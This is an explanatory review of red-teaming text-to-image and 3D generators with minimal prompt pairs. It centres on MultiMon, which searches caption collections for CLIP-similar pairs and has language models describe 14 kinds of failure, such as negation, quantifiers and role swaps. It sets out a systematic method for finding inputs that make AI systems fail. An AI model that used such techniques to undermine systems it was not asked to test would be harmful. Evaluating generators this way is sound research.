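# Finding Minimal Prompt Pairs That Make Image and 3D Generators Fail, with Language Models and Human Checks

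## How generators read prompts, and what counts as a failing prompt pair

A text-to-image generator produces a picture to match a written description, called the prompt. A text-to-3D generator does the same for objects and scenes that a viewer can rotate. With both, the output sometimes fails to match part of the prompt. For example, a user who asks for "a shelf with a few books" and then for "a shelf with many books" may get two equally crowded shelves. A minimal prompt pair is two prompts like these, which differ by a small edit but call for visibly different pictures.

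Researchers use such pairs for red-teaming, which here means looking for a system's failures before users encounter them. Most of the failures are ordinary, such as the wrong number of objects or a "not" that has no effect. Thinking up good pairs by hand is slow, and people tend to test for the mistakes they already expect. *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) therefore introduces MultiMon, a system that searches a collection of captions for suspicious pairs and has a language model generalise from them. People then look at the resulting images.

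### From prompt to picture

The part of a generator that draws cannot work on words, so a separate component, the text encoder, first turns the prompt into numbers. These numbers are called the prompt's embedding. In most current generators, the embedding has one list of numbers for each token, which is a word or piece of a word.

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes the design behind Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of generators. Generation starts from random noise. A neural network estimates which part of the noisy image is noise, removes some of it, and repeats this many times until a clean image remains. At every step, cross-attention layers feed the token lists into the network, so the wording of the prompt can steer what appears and where. To save computation, the network works on a compressed version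 of the image, which a decoder expands into pixels at the end. The network is trained to estimate noise using captioned real images to which the developers have added noise.

Generators of this kind are diffusion models. Zeng, Luo and colleagues report in *i1* (2026) that most leading systems are still diffusion models, now usually with a transformer (the architecture behind language models) as the drawing network. The main alternative is the autoregressive generator, which builds an image token by token, much as a language model builds a sentence. *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (2026) traces the development of both types. The reasoning behind prompt pairs applies equally to both.

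One prompt gives different pictures on different runs because the starting noise is random. A number called the seed fixes the noise, and the choice of seed affects whether the picture is correct as well as how it looks. Li, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Compositional Text-to-Image Generation with Reliable Random Seeds*, asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for given numbers of objects. With one seed, 14 of 16 images were correct, and with another only 3 were. In a larger test, they generated 480 images with each of five seeds, always asking for four objects, and used a vision-language model to count the objects. Accuracy ranged from 28.3% for the worst seed to 41.0% for the best. A single wrong picture may therefore be due as much to the seed as to the prompt.

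Newer generators seem to vary less from run to run. Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, found that current models often produce similar outputs, and *Breaking the Lock-in* (2026) describes the same tendency in composition and style. Two nearly identical prompts may well produce similar-looking pictures even when the generator has handled both correctly, so the detail to check is the one the edit should have changed.

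### CLIP, T5 and their successors

Early diffusion generators mostly took their text encoder from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Stable Diffusion 1.5 used only CLIP's text encoder. CLIP's training on 400 million image-text pairs pulled the embeddings of an image and its own caption together and pushed those of mismatched images and captions apart.

T5, the other relevant encoder, is a language model that learned from text only, by filling in missing stretches of it. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) reports that the encoder of the largest T5 has about 4.7 billion parameters, compared with 354 million for a large CLIP encoder. According to *oboro* (2025), T5 handles spatial phrases such as "a red cube on top of a blue sphere" better than CLIP. The generator DeepFloyd uses T5 instead of CLIP, while Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1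 use both.

More recent generators often use a full language model or vision-language model as the encoder, but this doesn't always give better results. In controlled comparisons, Zeng and colleagues got their best overall results from T5Gemma, which keeps T5's encoder-decoder design, ahead of both CLIP-style encoders and ordinary language models. *GRAN-TED* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists wrong counts, misread relations, attributes on the wrong object and ignored negations as failures that are still common despite the adoption of language models as encoders.

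### How close are two embeddings?

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which depends on the directions of two embeddings and not on their lengths. For embeddings a and b it is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries and |a| is the length of a. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that an encoder produced only two numbers per prompt, (3, 4) for "a shelf with a few books" and (4, 3) for "a shelf with many books". The sum of products is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Both embeddings have length 5, since 3² + 4² = 25. The cosine similarity is therefore 24/25, or 0.96, and the two point almost the same way. An embedding of (6, 8) would have a similarity of exactly 1 to (3, 4), because it is the same direction at twice the length. An embedding of (4, −3) would have a similarity of 0, because it stands at a right angle.

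Real embeddings are far longer. *Evaluating Semantic Variation in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports embeddings of 768 numbers for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 4,096 for DeepFloyd.

If an encoder gave two prompts exactly the same embedding, the drawing network would produce the same picture for both from the same starting noise. A cosine similarity of 0.96 doesn't guarantee matching pictures, because the network might respond strongly to a small difference. It might also respond weakly to a large one. Li, Yang and colleagues point out that current diffusion models use the whole sequence of token vectors, while this comparison uses a single vector per prompt. Cosine similarity is easy to compute, and a high value is a reason to suspect a pair, but someone still has to look at the pictures.

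### Where minimal pairs come from

Linguists have long used minimal pairs to find out which differences affect meaning in a language. "Sip" and "zip" differ in one sound and mean different things, which is evidence that s and z count as separate sounds in English.

The method also works for sentences. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) contains 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim", and tests whether language models give the grammatical sentence the higher probability. A single sentence's probability is hard to interpret alone, because it also depends on the sentence's length and how common its words are. These factors are nearly equal within a pair. Implausible sentences such as "Sam ran around some glaciers" don't distort the comparison, because both sentences in the pair are equally implausible.

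Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to whole test sets in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. Experts made small edits to existing test items so that the right answer changed, for instance changing "two" dogs to "three" while keeping the same picture. Models did markedly worse on the edited items than on the originals, by up to 25% in some cases. Gardner and colleagues distinguish their method from adversarial examples, where the tester's edit changes the model's answer but not the right answer. Minimal prompt pairs are like contrast sets because the edit changes what the right picture is, and the generator fails if its output stays the same.

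*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) extended the Winograd schema, a puzzle in which a small change to a sentence alters what a pronoun refers to, to images. Each of its 400 hand-made examples has two images and two captions, and the captions contain the same words in a different order. For example, swapping the two nouns in "the tree is in the shopping cart" puts the cart in the tree. A model has to match each caption to its image. A model that ignores word order can't tell the captions apart, though it could if they used different words.

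The strictest measure, the group score, counts an example as solved only if the right caption beats the wrong one for both images and the right image beats the wrong one for both captions. Random scores would pass 16.67% of the time. CLIP scored 8.00% and people scored 85.50%. More recently, *Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025) reports 69.75% for the language model GPT-4.1, and 91.38% under a new measure, which it describes as the first result above the human estimate. The new measure only requires the two correct pairings to have a higher combined score than the two incorrect ones. The comparison with people favors the model, because guessing passes the new measure half the time and the human figure comes from the old measure, with crowd workers who saw one image and one caption at a time.

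Winoground tests models that judge existing images, but its captions can also serve as prompts for testing a generator. The two prompts in a pair can differ by any small edit, such as replacing "few" with "many", whereas Winoground's captions differ only in word order.

### What a pair adds to a single failed prompt

Suppose a generator produces a packed shelf from the prompt "a shelf with a few books". One image isn't enough to tell whether the word "few" had no effect, the seed was a bad one, or the prompt steered the generator toward a sparse shelf but the image still ended up with too many books.

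Running "a shelf with many books" from the same starting noise changes only the quantifier. If the second shelf looks just like the first, the change made no visible difference. If it is twice as full, the generator does respond to the quantifier, and the problem with the first picture has another cause. Testing several seeds and several pairs with the same contrast gives stronger evidence, for the reason given in the seed experiments above.

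A pair isolates a piece of wording, but finding the faulty component takes more work. The encoder may have given "few" and "many" nearly the same embedding, or the drawing network may have failed to use the difference between them. Zhu, Sun and colleagues concluded from their experiments that the drawing network plays a crucial part in handling changes of meaning, and that earlier work had overlooked this by concentrating on text encoders. The pair also can't rule out a deeper cause, such as training images in which nearly every shelf was full, though it would show that "few" was too weak to overcome that bias.

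### The argument from erroneous agreement

An erroneous agreement occurs when a system treats two inputs with different meanings as the same. Tong and colleagues base their method on an argument about such cases. If no picture can correctly answer both prompts, and the generator produces the same picture for both, then that picture is wrong for at least one of them.

If two prompts exclude each other but their outputs agree, at least one output is wrong. We can detect this from the meaning of the prompts and a comparison of the outputs, whereas an ordinary test requires either a reference answer or someone who checks each output against its prompt. This makes a large automatic search possible. The comparison doesn't show which output is wrong, and both can be, as when "four chairs" and "six chairs" both produce eight chairs.

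Two outputs count as "the same picture" if they do not differ in the respect that the prompts require, even if their pixels differ, as they nearly always will with different seeds. The prompts must also exclude each other, so that no single picture can fit both. "A dog" and "a brown dog" differ in meaning, but a picture of a brown dog fits both, so a generator that draws one for each prompt has not failed.

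Searching for prompts that produce matching pictures also misses many failures. If "three cups" produces five cups and "four cups" produces six, both pictures are wrong, but the search misses them because they differ. It also misses cases where only one of two differing pictures is wrong. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses some failures. Gardner and colleagues similarly note that contrast sets can show that a model gets a distinction wrong but cannot confirm that it gets it right.

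The possible cases are these:

| | Outputs do not differ | Outputs differ |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompts should give different pictures** | Erroneous agreement: at least one output is wrong | No verdict: both may be right, or one or both may be wrong |
| **Prompts should give the same pictures** | Equivalent pair: the agreement is correct, and the tester discards the pair | No failure shown: the difference may come from the random start, and the tester discards the pair |

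The left-hand column can be confusing because "visually identical" describes both of its entries. If the outputs for "a few books" and "many books" are visually identical, the generator has failed. But "a nice house" and "a lovely house", an example from Tong and colleagues, never called for different pictures, so we should expect identical outputs. Their paper uses the idea in both ways. They set a similarity threshold to catch pairs whose images are "visually indistinguishable", which is the failure they are looking for. They also remark that "a wind turbine at rest" and "a wind turbine in motion" might be visually identical in a still image, which would be a fault in the prompt pair.

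Whether a pair is valid also depends on what the generator makes. The turbine pair is doubtful for still images but works for video, which can show whether the blades are turning. A list of pairs that suits one kind of generator therefore needs rechecking before use on another.

Equivalent prompts can still be useful as a control. Zhu, Sun and colleagues pair each test sentence with one rewording that changes the meaning and one that keeps it. A picture of "a mouse chasing a cat" should look like one of "a cat being chased by a mouse" but not like one of "a cat chasing a mouse". A generator that changed its picture at every rewording would do well on the contrasting prompts but badly on the equivalent ones, so the researchers subtract the change they measure for equivalent prompts from the change they measure for contrasting prompts.

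## MultiMon: finding failing prompt pairs with text embeddings

MultiMon first searches a large collection of captions for pairs that have similar CLIP embeddings but different meanings, a step Tong and colleagues call "scraping". A language model then looks for patterns in these pairs and describes each kind of failure in words (GPT-4 found 14 kinds). Finally, a language model writes new pairs from each description. The later steps depend heavily on scraping because the language model generalises from the scraped pairs.

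### How the search works

MultiMon computes two cosine similarities for every possible pair of captions in the collection. One compares the captions' CLIP embeddings, and a high value suggests that a generator built on CLIP would draw the same picture for both. The other compares embeddings from DistilRoBERTa, a small language model trained only on text, and a low value suggests that the captions mean different things. MultiMon keeps the pairs whose DistilRoBERTa similarity is below 0.7, ranks them by CLIP similarity and returns the top 150. Tong and colleagues chose 150 so that all the pairs would fit into one prompt for the language model.

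Suppose the collection had only three captions and MultiMon had to return one pair. The similarities in this table are invented:

| Pair | CLIP similarity | DistilRoBERTa similarity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a table with many cups" / "a table with lots of cups" | 0.97 | 0.94 | Dropped, because 0.94 is above 0.7 |
| "a table with a few cups" / "a table with many cups" | 0.95 | 0.64 | Returned |
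| "a table with a few cups" / "a table with lots of cups" | 0.92 | 0.67 | Passes the 0.7 limit but ranks lower |

The captions with "many cups" and "lots of cups" have the highest CLIP similarity, but they are equivalent. The DistilRoBERTa limit is meant to remove such pairs.

If the collection also contained "a dog asleep on a sofa", its pairs with the cup captions would easily pass the 0.7 limit, since the captions have almost nothing in common. Only the CLIP ranking would keep these pairs out of the results. The pseudocode in the paper's appendix includes the DistilRoBERTa limit but leaves out the CLIP ranking, so a program that followed it literally would collect mostly unrelated captions.

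The procedure doesn't require the two captions to differ by only a small edit. The 0.7 limit even makes such pairs less likely, since text encoders tend to give high similarity scores to captions that share most of their words. The pairs it finds are still often close to minimal, such as a tall glass and a short glass on a table.

### The two caption collections

Tong and colleagues ran the search on two collections. MS-COCO has about five human-written captions per photograph. SNLI is a dataset for testing whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. Its starting sentences are also photo captions, and crowd workers added sentences that follow from them, contradict them or do neither. SNLI therefore contains many short sentences that describe similar scenes but can't all be true, which suits a search for contrasting prompts.

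The choice of collection affects what the system finds, because the search can only find contrasts that appear in the captions. Only the COCO pairs led the language models to failures about time, such as confusing an event with the moment before it, and only the SNLI pairs led them to failures about numbers.

The search can also focus on one application. Tong and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether the difference between the two captions in each pair was important for self-driving, and kept only the pairs for which it answered yes. By default, their published code skips this filter, searches MS-COCO and saves 150 pairs to a file. The user then pastes the pairs into the language model's prompt by hand.

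### The size of the search

A collection of n captions contains n × (n − 1) / 2 possible pairs. This gives the following totals for the two collections:

| | SNLI | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Captions | 157,351 | 616,767 |
| Possible pairs | about 12.4 billion | about 190.2 billion |
| Pairs that Tong and colleagues count as erroneous agreements | 33,922 | 2,131,440 |
| Share of possible pairs | 1 in 365,000 | 1 in 89,000 |

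Tong and colleagues attribute the large yields to the number of pairs growing with the square of the number of captions. That explains only part of the difference between the collections, since COCO has about 15 times as many possible pairs as SNLI but 63 times as many erroneous agreements. COCO's use of several captions for each photograph may also contribute. CLIP's training pulls all of them toward the same image, so two captions of one photograph may have similar CLIP embeddings even if they mention different details. Many of these pairs would be harmless, since a single picture fits both captions.

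The totals also need some caution because the appendix doesn't give a minimum CLIP similarity for them. The number of pairs depends on that minimum, although their ranking doesn't. The language model's prompt includes only 150 pairs, which is less than 0.5% of the SNLI total and less than 0.01% of the COCO total.

The search takes little compute because it doesn't generate any images. Each caption goes through the two encoders once, which for COCO means about 1.2 million encodings. Comparing two captions then only requires multiplying and adding the numbers in their embeddings. CLIP embeddings have 768 numbers each, so comparing all the COCO pairs under CLIP takes about 146 trillion multiplications, which a modern graphics card can do in minutes.

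Generating outputs takes far longer, and some of the generators that Tong and colleagues tested needed over a minute per output. At one minute each, producing a single output for every COCO caption would take one machine 428 days, and someone would still have to compare the outputs. An image generator that needs five seconds would finish in about 36 days, or several times that with several seeds per caption. Searching with embeddings therefore saves the most time for slow outputs such as video and 3D objects. The resulting list of pairs can also be reused, because it depends on the text encoder and not on any one generator.

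### Does a high similarity mean a wrong picture?

This efficiency depends on the assumption that prompts with close CLIP embeddings lead to matching pictures. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that a generator could in principle use even a small difference between embeddings to produce different pictures, so the similarity at which failures become likely depends on the generator. For the newly written pairs, they set the threshold at 0.88 after comparing similarities with people's judgments of the images.

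Two embeddings with a similarity of 0.88 are still a fair distance apart. If we scale both to length 1, the distance between them is √(2 − 2 × 0.88), or about 0.49, and the angle is about 28 degrees. At a similarity of 0.995, the distance is still 0.1.

*On Erroneous Agreements of CLIP Image Embeddings* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024) challenges the assumption most directly and lists MultiMon among the works that rely on it. Its experiments concern images, not prompts. They use pairs of photographs from the What'sUp benchmark that differ as little as possible except in the position of one object, such as a dog to the left or right of a table. Li, Koh and Du gave two models both photographs and both captions, and asked them to choose the right caption for each photograph. The models were CLIP itself and LLaVA-1.5, which feeds the output of the same CLIP image encoder into a language model with about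 seven billion parameters. A model got credit for a pair only if it captioned both photographs correctly, which random guessing achieves 25% of the time.

| What changes between the photographs | Average CLIP similarity of the two images | Pairs CLIP got right | Pairs LLaVA-1.5 got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left/right, first set of photographs | 0.995 | 1.9% | 98.1% |
| On/under | 0.971 | 23.3% | 60.2% |
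| Left/right, other set | 0.955 | 10.8% | 100% |
| Front/behind | 0.902 | 7.8% | 97.1% |

CLIP did worse than guessing on every set, while LLaVA-1.5 got nearly all the pairs right in three of the four. The image encoder must have preserved the information about position, since LLaVA-1.5 had no other access to the photographs. Image similarity was also a poor predictor of which pairs would be hard for LLaVA-1.5. The model scored 98.1% on the most similar images and did worst on a set with a lower average similarity.

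Li, Koh and Du show how this is possible with a small example. The vectors (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10) have a cosine similarity of 0.989, yet their entries run in opposite orders. Checking whether the first number is larger than the last tells them apart. CLIP can't make this check because it matches an image to a caption by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, so two nearly parallel image embeddings get nearly the same score with any caption. LLaVA-1.5 passes the encoder's output through further layers that can pick out small differences.

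They also looked for other explanations of the gap. CLIP stayed near chance after further training on LLaVA-1.5's data, and also when given a stronger text encoder. The retitled 2025 version, *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, reports that models of LLaVA's type still beat CLIP when both must use cosine similarity. The conclusion is limited, however, because LLaVA-1.5 receives a separate vector for each patch of the image, while the similarities in the table compare a single vector per image. The experiment therefore shows that the encoder's full output contains the difference, but not that the single vector does.

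The same paper also contains evidence in MultiMon's favor. MMVP is a benchmark of image pairs chosen in much the same way as MultiMon's captions, with a similarity above 0.95 under CLIP and below 0.6 under DINOv2, another image encoder. LLaVA-1.5 scored 25.3% on these pairs, about the same as guessing. Li, Koh and Du attribute this to the model using the information poorly, not lacking it. When they required only that the model lean more toward the right caption for one image than for the other, it scored 73.3%, where guessing would give 50%. Their reading is reasonable, but either cause would produce failures that a tester wants to find. In this case, selecting pairs with high similarity under one encoder and low similarity under another found pairs that the larger model, LLaVA-1.5, usually got wrong.

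### Evidence from CLIP's text embeddings

The closest counterpart for prompts is *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2026). A bag-of-words model ignores word order, so it treats "a blue cylinder and a red cube" and "a red cylinder and a blue cube" as the same text. Earlier work had found that CLIP behaves this way when it matches images with captions, and Koishigarina and colleagues confirmed it. Given a correct caption and one with the attributes swapped, CLIP picked the correct one between 50% and 56% of the time on three synthetic datasets.

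They then trained linear classifiers on the text embeddings alone. Each classifier predicted an attribute of one object, such as the color of the cube, for combinations that were not in its training data. Accuracy was between 99% and 100%, compared with 12% or 25% for guessing, depending on the dataset. It stayed above 80% as they added more objects to the description.

As a check, Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders to register which attributes occur without linking them to objects. Classifiers on those text embeddings still reached 85%, so high accuracy is less impressive here than it looks. CLIP's result is clearly better than that, and another experiment supports it. With both encoders frozen, applying a single matrix to CLIP's text embeddings raised the matching accuracy on one dataset from 58% to 95%. A linear transformation can rearrange the information in an embedding but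 can't restore details of a caption that the encoder had lost.

All of this concerns attributes and the objects they belong to. Koishigarina and colleagues explicitly leave out negation and spatial relations, and for some of the contrasts they don't cover, the evidence points the other way. In *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) trained a T5 model to rebuild whole captions from the single vector that a text encoder produces. With the larger of two CLIP encoders, it exactly reproduced 28.5% of the captions without negations or plural counts. The figure was 7.8% for captions like "a cat that is not yawning", 3.0% for captions like "two cats", and zero for captions like "two cats and four dogs". The size of the vector wasn't the obstacle in principle, since an encoder they trained for the purpose produced somewhat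 longer vectors from which 92.9% of the captions without negations or counts could be rebuilt.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because their tests differed in difficulty. The linear classifiers had to choose from at most eight attributes for a known object, while the T5 model had to produce every word of the sentence. Exact matching also counts "three of shrimp" as a failed reconstruction of "three shrimps", even though the number is right. A failed reconstruction therefore doesn't prove that the information is missing, but a successful classifier is good evidence that it is present. The evidence that CLIP's text encoder loses information looks strongest for negation and numbers, and weak for attributes.

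Another problem is that the similarity between two CLIP text embeddings may be unreliable. *Cross the Gap* (2025) argues that this is true for any two inputs of the same type, because CLIP is trained only to compare images with texts. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) disputes this for images. It attributes poor results to ambiguity in the task, since two images with opposite labels may have so much else in common that a high similarity is justified. The same explanation fits minimal prompt pairs well. "A shelf with a few books" and "a shelf with many books" describe almost the same scene, so even a perfect encoder might reasonably place them close together.

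### What the drawing network can recover

*Magnet* (2024) points out that CLIP's training directly optimizes only the vector at the end of the text, although a generator also uses the vectors for the individual words. In CLIP's text encoder, each word's vector depends only on that word and the words before it. The word vectors for "a cat chases a dog" and "a dog chases a cat" therefore differ from the first noun onward, even if the two final vectors are very similar.

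Stable Diffusion seems to benefit from this extra input. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2023) tested whether diffusion models can choose the right caption for an image, scoring each caption by how well the network removes noise when given that caption. On tasks that required linking attributes to objects, CLIP did no better than chance, while Stable Diffusion could link shapes with colors but couldn't do the tasks about position. The paper suggests that cross-attention gives Stable Diffusion an advantage, since CLIP encodes text and images separately and compares them only at the end.

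Generators don't necessarily use everything the encoder provides. *Improving Compositional Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generative Models via Enhanced Text Embeddings* (2024) added a linear layer between CLIP's text encoder and Stable Diffusion's drawing network to combine each word's vector with those of its neighbors. With the drawing network frozen, this layer alone made the generator noticeably better at putting attributes on the right objects. The paper attributes the original failures to CLIP's embedding space, but its result suggests, more specifically, that the vectors contained the information in a form the drawing network couldn't use well.

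Tong and colleagues expected CLIP's failures to be hard to fix after the fact, because most generators would need retraining on any corrected embeddings. But at least for attributes, adding a small layer brought a clear improvement without retraining the drawing network. Negation and numbers may be harder to fix if the encoder does lose them.

The assumption behind MultiMon's search therefore works better for choosing which pairs to test than for explaining why they fail.

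### What DistilRoBERTa can get wrong

The other half of the search depends on DistilRoBERTa to detect when two captions differ in meaning. Missing a real difference has different consequences from detecting a false one.

MultiMon discards a good pair when DistilRoBERTa gives a high similarity to captions that call for different pictures. Tong and colleagues accepted this risk and set the limit low to keep duplicates out, though they noted that many pairs with different meanings score above 0.7. Their later check on newly written pairs supports this. Annotators judged whether the two prompts in each pair would produce visually identical images, and most pairs called for different images at every level of DistilRoBERTa similarity. Tong and colleagues therefore set no DistilRoBERTa limit for the new pairs.

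The good pairs that MultiMon loses are probably not a random sample. If they were, losing them would do little harm, because there are millions of candidates for 150 places. Kamath and colleagues also tested SBERT, a text-only sentence encoder that serves a similar purpose to DistilRoBERTa. More captions could be rebuilt from its embeddings (41.6%) than from CLIP's, but it had some of the same weaknesses. The T5 model turned its embedding of "a dentist after examining an ape" into "an ape after examining a dentist". Captions such as "two cats and four dogs" were never rebuilt correctly from either encoder's embeddings. If DistilRoBERTa has similar weaknesses, it will give some contrasting captions a high similarity for the same reason that CLIP does, and the search will discard them as duplicates. MultiMon finds cases where CLIP and DistilRoBERTa disagree, so it has difficulty detecting a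 weakness they share, although role swaps like the cat and the dog were among the 14 kinds of failure.

If DistilRoBERTa gives a low similarity to captions that fit the same picture, MultiMon keeps a pair that shows no failure. Two people describing one photograph in different words could easily produce such a pair. The argument from erroneous agreement requires that the captions exclude each other, and a low similarity can't establish that. For example, Tong and colleagues include "two girls walking down the street" and "two women walking down the street" among their illustrative scraped pairs, but a picture of two young women would arguably fit both. The search can't remove these pairs, so some may reach the language model as supposed examples of failure.

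### Building colliding sentences instead of searching for them

An earlier method needs no caption collection. In *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020) start from a given sentence and construct an unrelated text that a language-processing model rates as similar to it. For a news sentence about two executives who would report directly to a Mr So, they produced a string of unconnected words beginning "primera metaphysical declaration dung", to which the model assigned a 99.5% probability of being a paraphrase. Another version of the method, which generates more natural text, produced a phrase about someone joining the New York Giants in 1990, with a probability of 81.7%.

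Tong and colleagues call this the closest work to their own and suggest that it could replace the scraping step. The search would no longer depend on the contents of a caption collection, and there would be little doubt that the two texts differ in meaning. But the collisions would be much less useful for the steps that follow. Few users would type random words into an image generator, and even the readable phrase shares nothing with its target that would point to a particular weakness. A language model can infer from "a few cups" and "many cups" that the encoder has trouble with quantifiers, because the two captions are otherwise the same, but it cannot make that kind of inference from a sentence about executives and a phrase about a football team.

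## MultiMon: sorting pairs into kinds of failure and writing new ones

A list of 150 caption pairs is of limited use to a developer, who needs to know what kinds of wording cause failures. The language model's descriptions are meant to identify these, and each one is a hypothesis about the text encoder. For example, if the encoder ignores words like "few" and "many", new pairs that differ only in those words should also get similar embeddings.

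### From 150 pairs to a description, and from a description to new pairs

Tong and colleagues first ask the language model to memorise the 150 pairs. They then explain that an embedding model encodes the two sentences in each pair very similarly even though they convey different concepts, and ask what general types of failure the pairs have in common. They tell the language model to list as many as it can, stick to the examples, focus on visually important differences, and make each description specific enough for someone to write more failing pairs from it. For the quantifier failure, for example, GPT-4 writes that embedding models may confuse sentences with "few", "some" and "many", so that a generated image contains the wrong number of objects.

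The language model receives no pictures or similarity scores, and the prompt presents all the pairs as real failures. Some scraped pairs, such as the two girls and the two women mentioned above, arguably fit the same picture, but the prompt includes no instruction to exclude them.

A language model's answers vary between runs, so Tong and colleagues asked each model the question three times and combined the results.

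The language model then receives one description at a time and has to write pairs of sentences that an encoder with the described weakness might confuse, although the two sentences would call for different images. GPT-4 could write at most 41 pairs in one response, so Tong and colleagues asked twice in the same session and got 82 pairs for each kind of failure. The success rate is the share of these pairs whose CLIP similarity exceeds 0.88.

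The description needs to be tested on new pairs because MultiMon selected the scraped pairs for their high CLIP similarity, so they would pass even if the description were wrong. The new pairs are generated from the description and left unfiltered. If the description is vague or mistaken, CLIP should be able to tell the two prompts apart in many of these pairs.

### The 14 kinds

With GPT-4 in both roles, MultiMon found the 14 kinds of failure in the table below. GPT-4 wrote most of the example pairs. The paper prints them in unlabelled groups, so their placement in the table is based on their content. The pair for negation comes from an experiment on self-driving, and the pair for subject identity is one of the scraped pairs. The paper has no examples for near synonyms or homonyms, so the pairs in those two rows were invented for this table.

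| Kind of failure | Example pair | Average CLIP similarity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "the car is stopping" / "the car is not stopping" | 0.952 | 100% |
| Quantifiers | "a bowl with many apples" / "a bowl with few apples" | 0.950 | 98.7% |
| Temporal differences | "a flower blooming in spring" / "a flower that will bloom in spring" | 0.924 | 96.2% |
| Semantic roles (bag-of-words) | "a girl pushing a boy" / "a boy pushing a girl" | 0.928 | 91.5% |
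| Absence vs presence | "a sky with clouds" / "a sky without clouds" | 0.933 | 91.5% |
| Spatial relations | "a bookshelf next to a window" / "a bookshelf far from a window" | 0.930 | 89.6% |
| Subtle differences | "a curious cat" / "a scared cat" | 0.917 | 86.6% |
| Numerical differences | "two children playing soccer" / "four children playing soccer" | 0.906 | 72.0% |
| Near synonyms | "a man strolling on a beach" / "a man marching on a beach" | 0.887 | 65.9% |
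| Granularity (intensity) | "a light rain falling on the street" / "a heavy downpour on the street" | 0.887 | 62.5% |
| Subject identity | "two girls walking down the street" / "two women walking down the street" | 0.875 | 62.2% |
| Actions and states | "a dog barking at the mailman" / "a dog sleeping on the porch" | 0.854 | 41.5% |
| Attributes | "a tall pine tree" / "a short pine tree" | 0.823 | 35.3% |
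| Homonyms | "a bat in a cave" / "a bat in a sports bag" | 0.758 | 1.2% |

According to the paper's text, 12 of the 14 kinds of failure have a success rate of at least 50%, but the results table shows only 11. Actions, attributes and homonyms are all below 50%.

GPT-4 wrote 82 new pairs for each of the 14 kinds of failure, or 1,148 in total, and about 816 of them (71%) passed the threshold. Tong and colleagues report "over one thousand new individual failures", which seems to count every pair that GPT-4 wrote, including those that CLIP told apart.

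The order in the middle of the table is uncertain. With 82 pairs, the standard error of a rate near 60% is about 5 percentage points, which is more than the whole gap between near synonyms and subject identity. The average similarities for near synonyms and granularity are barely above 0.88, so a slightly higher threshold could bring both rates below 50%.

The rate for homonyms is one pair out of 82, probably because a word such as "bat" changes its meaning only when the words around it change too. CLIP can use those other words to tell the prompts apart, so the pairs hardly test whether it can separate the two meanings of "bat".

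### How much depends on the language model?

Tong and colleagues gave the scraped pairs to three language models. GPT-4 found 14 kinds of failure, Claude v1.3 found 11 and GPT-3.5 found 8. GPT-4 then wrote new pairs from each model's descriptions, so the success rates can be used to compare the descriptions. For the five kinds that all three models found, the average success rate was 80.2% with GPT-4's descriptions, 83.3% with Claude's and 69.5% with GPT-3.5's. Tong and colleagues therefore expect MultiMon to improve as language models do. All three models are now several generations old, so the exact rates matter less than how much they varied with the choice of model.

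That choice mattered even more when it came to writing the pairs. In a second comparison, each model wrote new pairs from GPT-4's descriptions of the first seven kinds on its list:

| Kind of failure | Pairs by GPT-4 | Pairs by Claude v1.3 | Pairs by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Temporal differences | 96.2% | 97.0% | 4.2% |
| Quantifiers | 98.7% | 65.8% | 0.0% |
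| Semantic roles | 91.5% | 100% | 76.4% |
| Absence vs presence | 91.5% | 90.2% | 11.4% |
| Homonyms | 1.2% | 51.1% | 0.0% |
| Subtle differences | 86.6% | 100% | 80.3% |

GPT-4 wrote pairs that nearly always passed when given the description of the quantifier failure, while none of GPT-3.5's pairs from the same description passed. Someone who had only GPT-3.5 might have concluded that CLIP handles quantifiers well. GPT-4 did worse on homonyms, where almost none of its pairs passed, compared with half of Claude's. A low success rate can therefore mean either that the description is wrong or that the model wrote poor pairs from a correct one.

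Shared words push similarity scores up, so a writer can raise the success rate by making smaller edits. "A flower blooming in spring" and "a flower that will bloom in spring" have most of their content in common. The barking dog and the sleeping dog have little in common except the dog, and GPT-4's pairs about actions had one of the lowest success rates. Some of the gap in success rates between kinds of failure may reflect how much of each sentence GPT-4 rewrote. A useful control would be a set of equivalent pairs with equally small edits, like those that Zhu, Sun and colleagues used for images. If CLIP scored "a bowl with many apples" and "a bowl with lots of apples" as no more similar than "many apples" and "few apples", that would be much better evidence that it confuses quantifiers.

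The scraping step would be unnecessary if language models could list these weaknesses from their training data alone. To check, Tong and colleagues asked GPT-4 for failures without including the scraped pairs in the prompt. It named only two of the 14 kinds, subtle differences and homonyms, with an average success rate of 29.3%. With the scraped pairs, the same two kinds averaged 43.9%, which is a fairer comparison than the 71% for all 14 kinds. Subtle differences rose from 53.7% to 86.6%, while homonyms fell from 4.9% to 1.2%.

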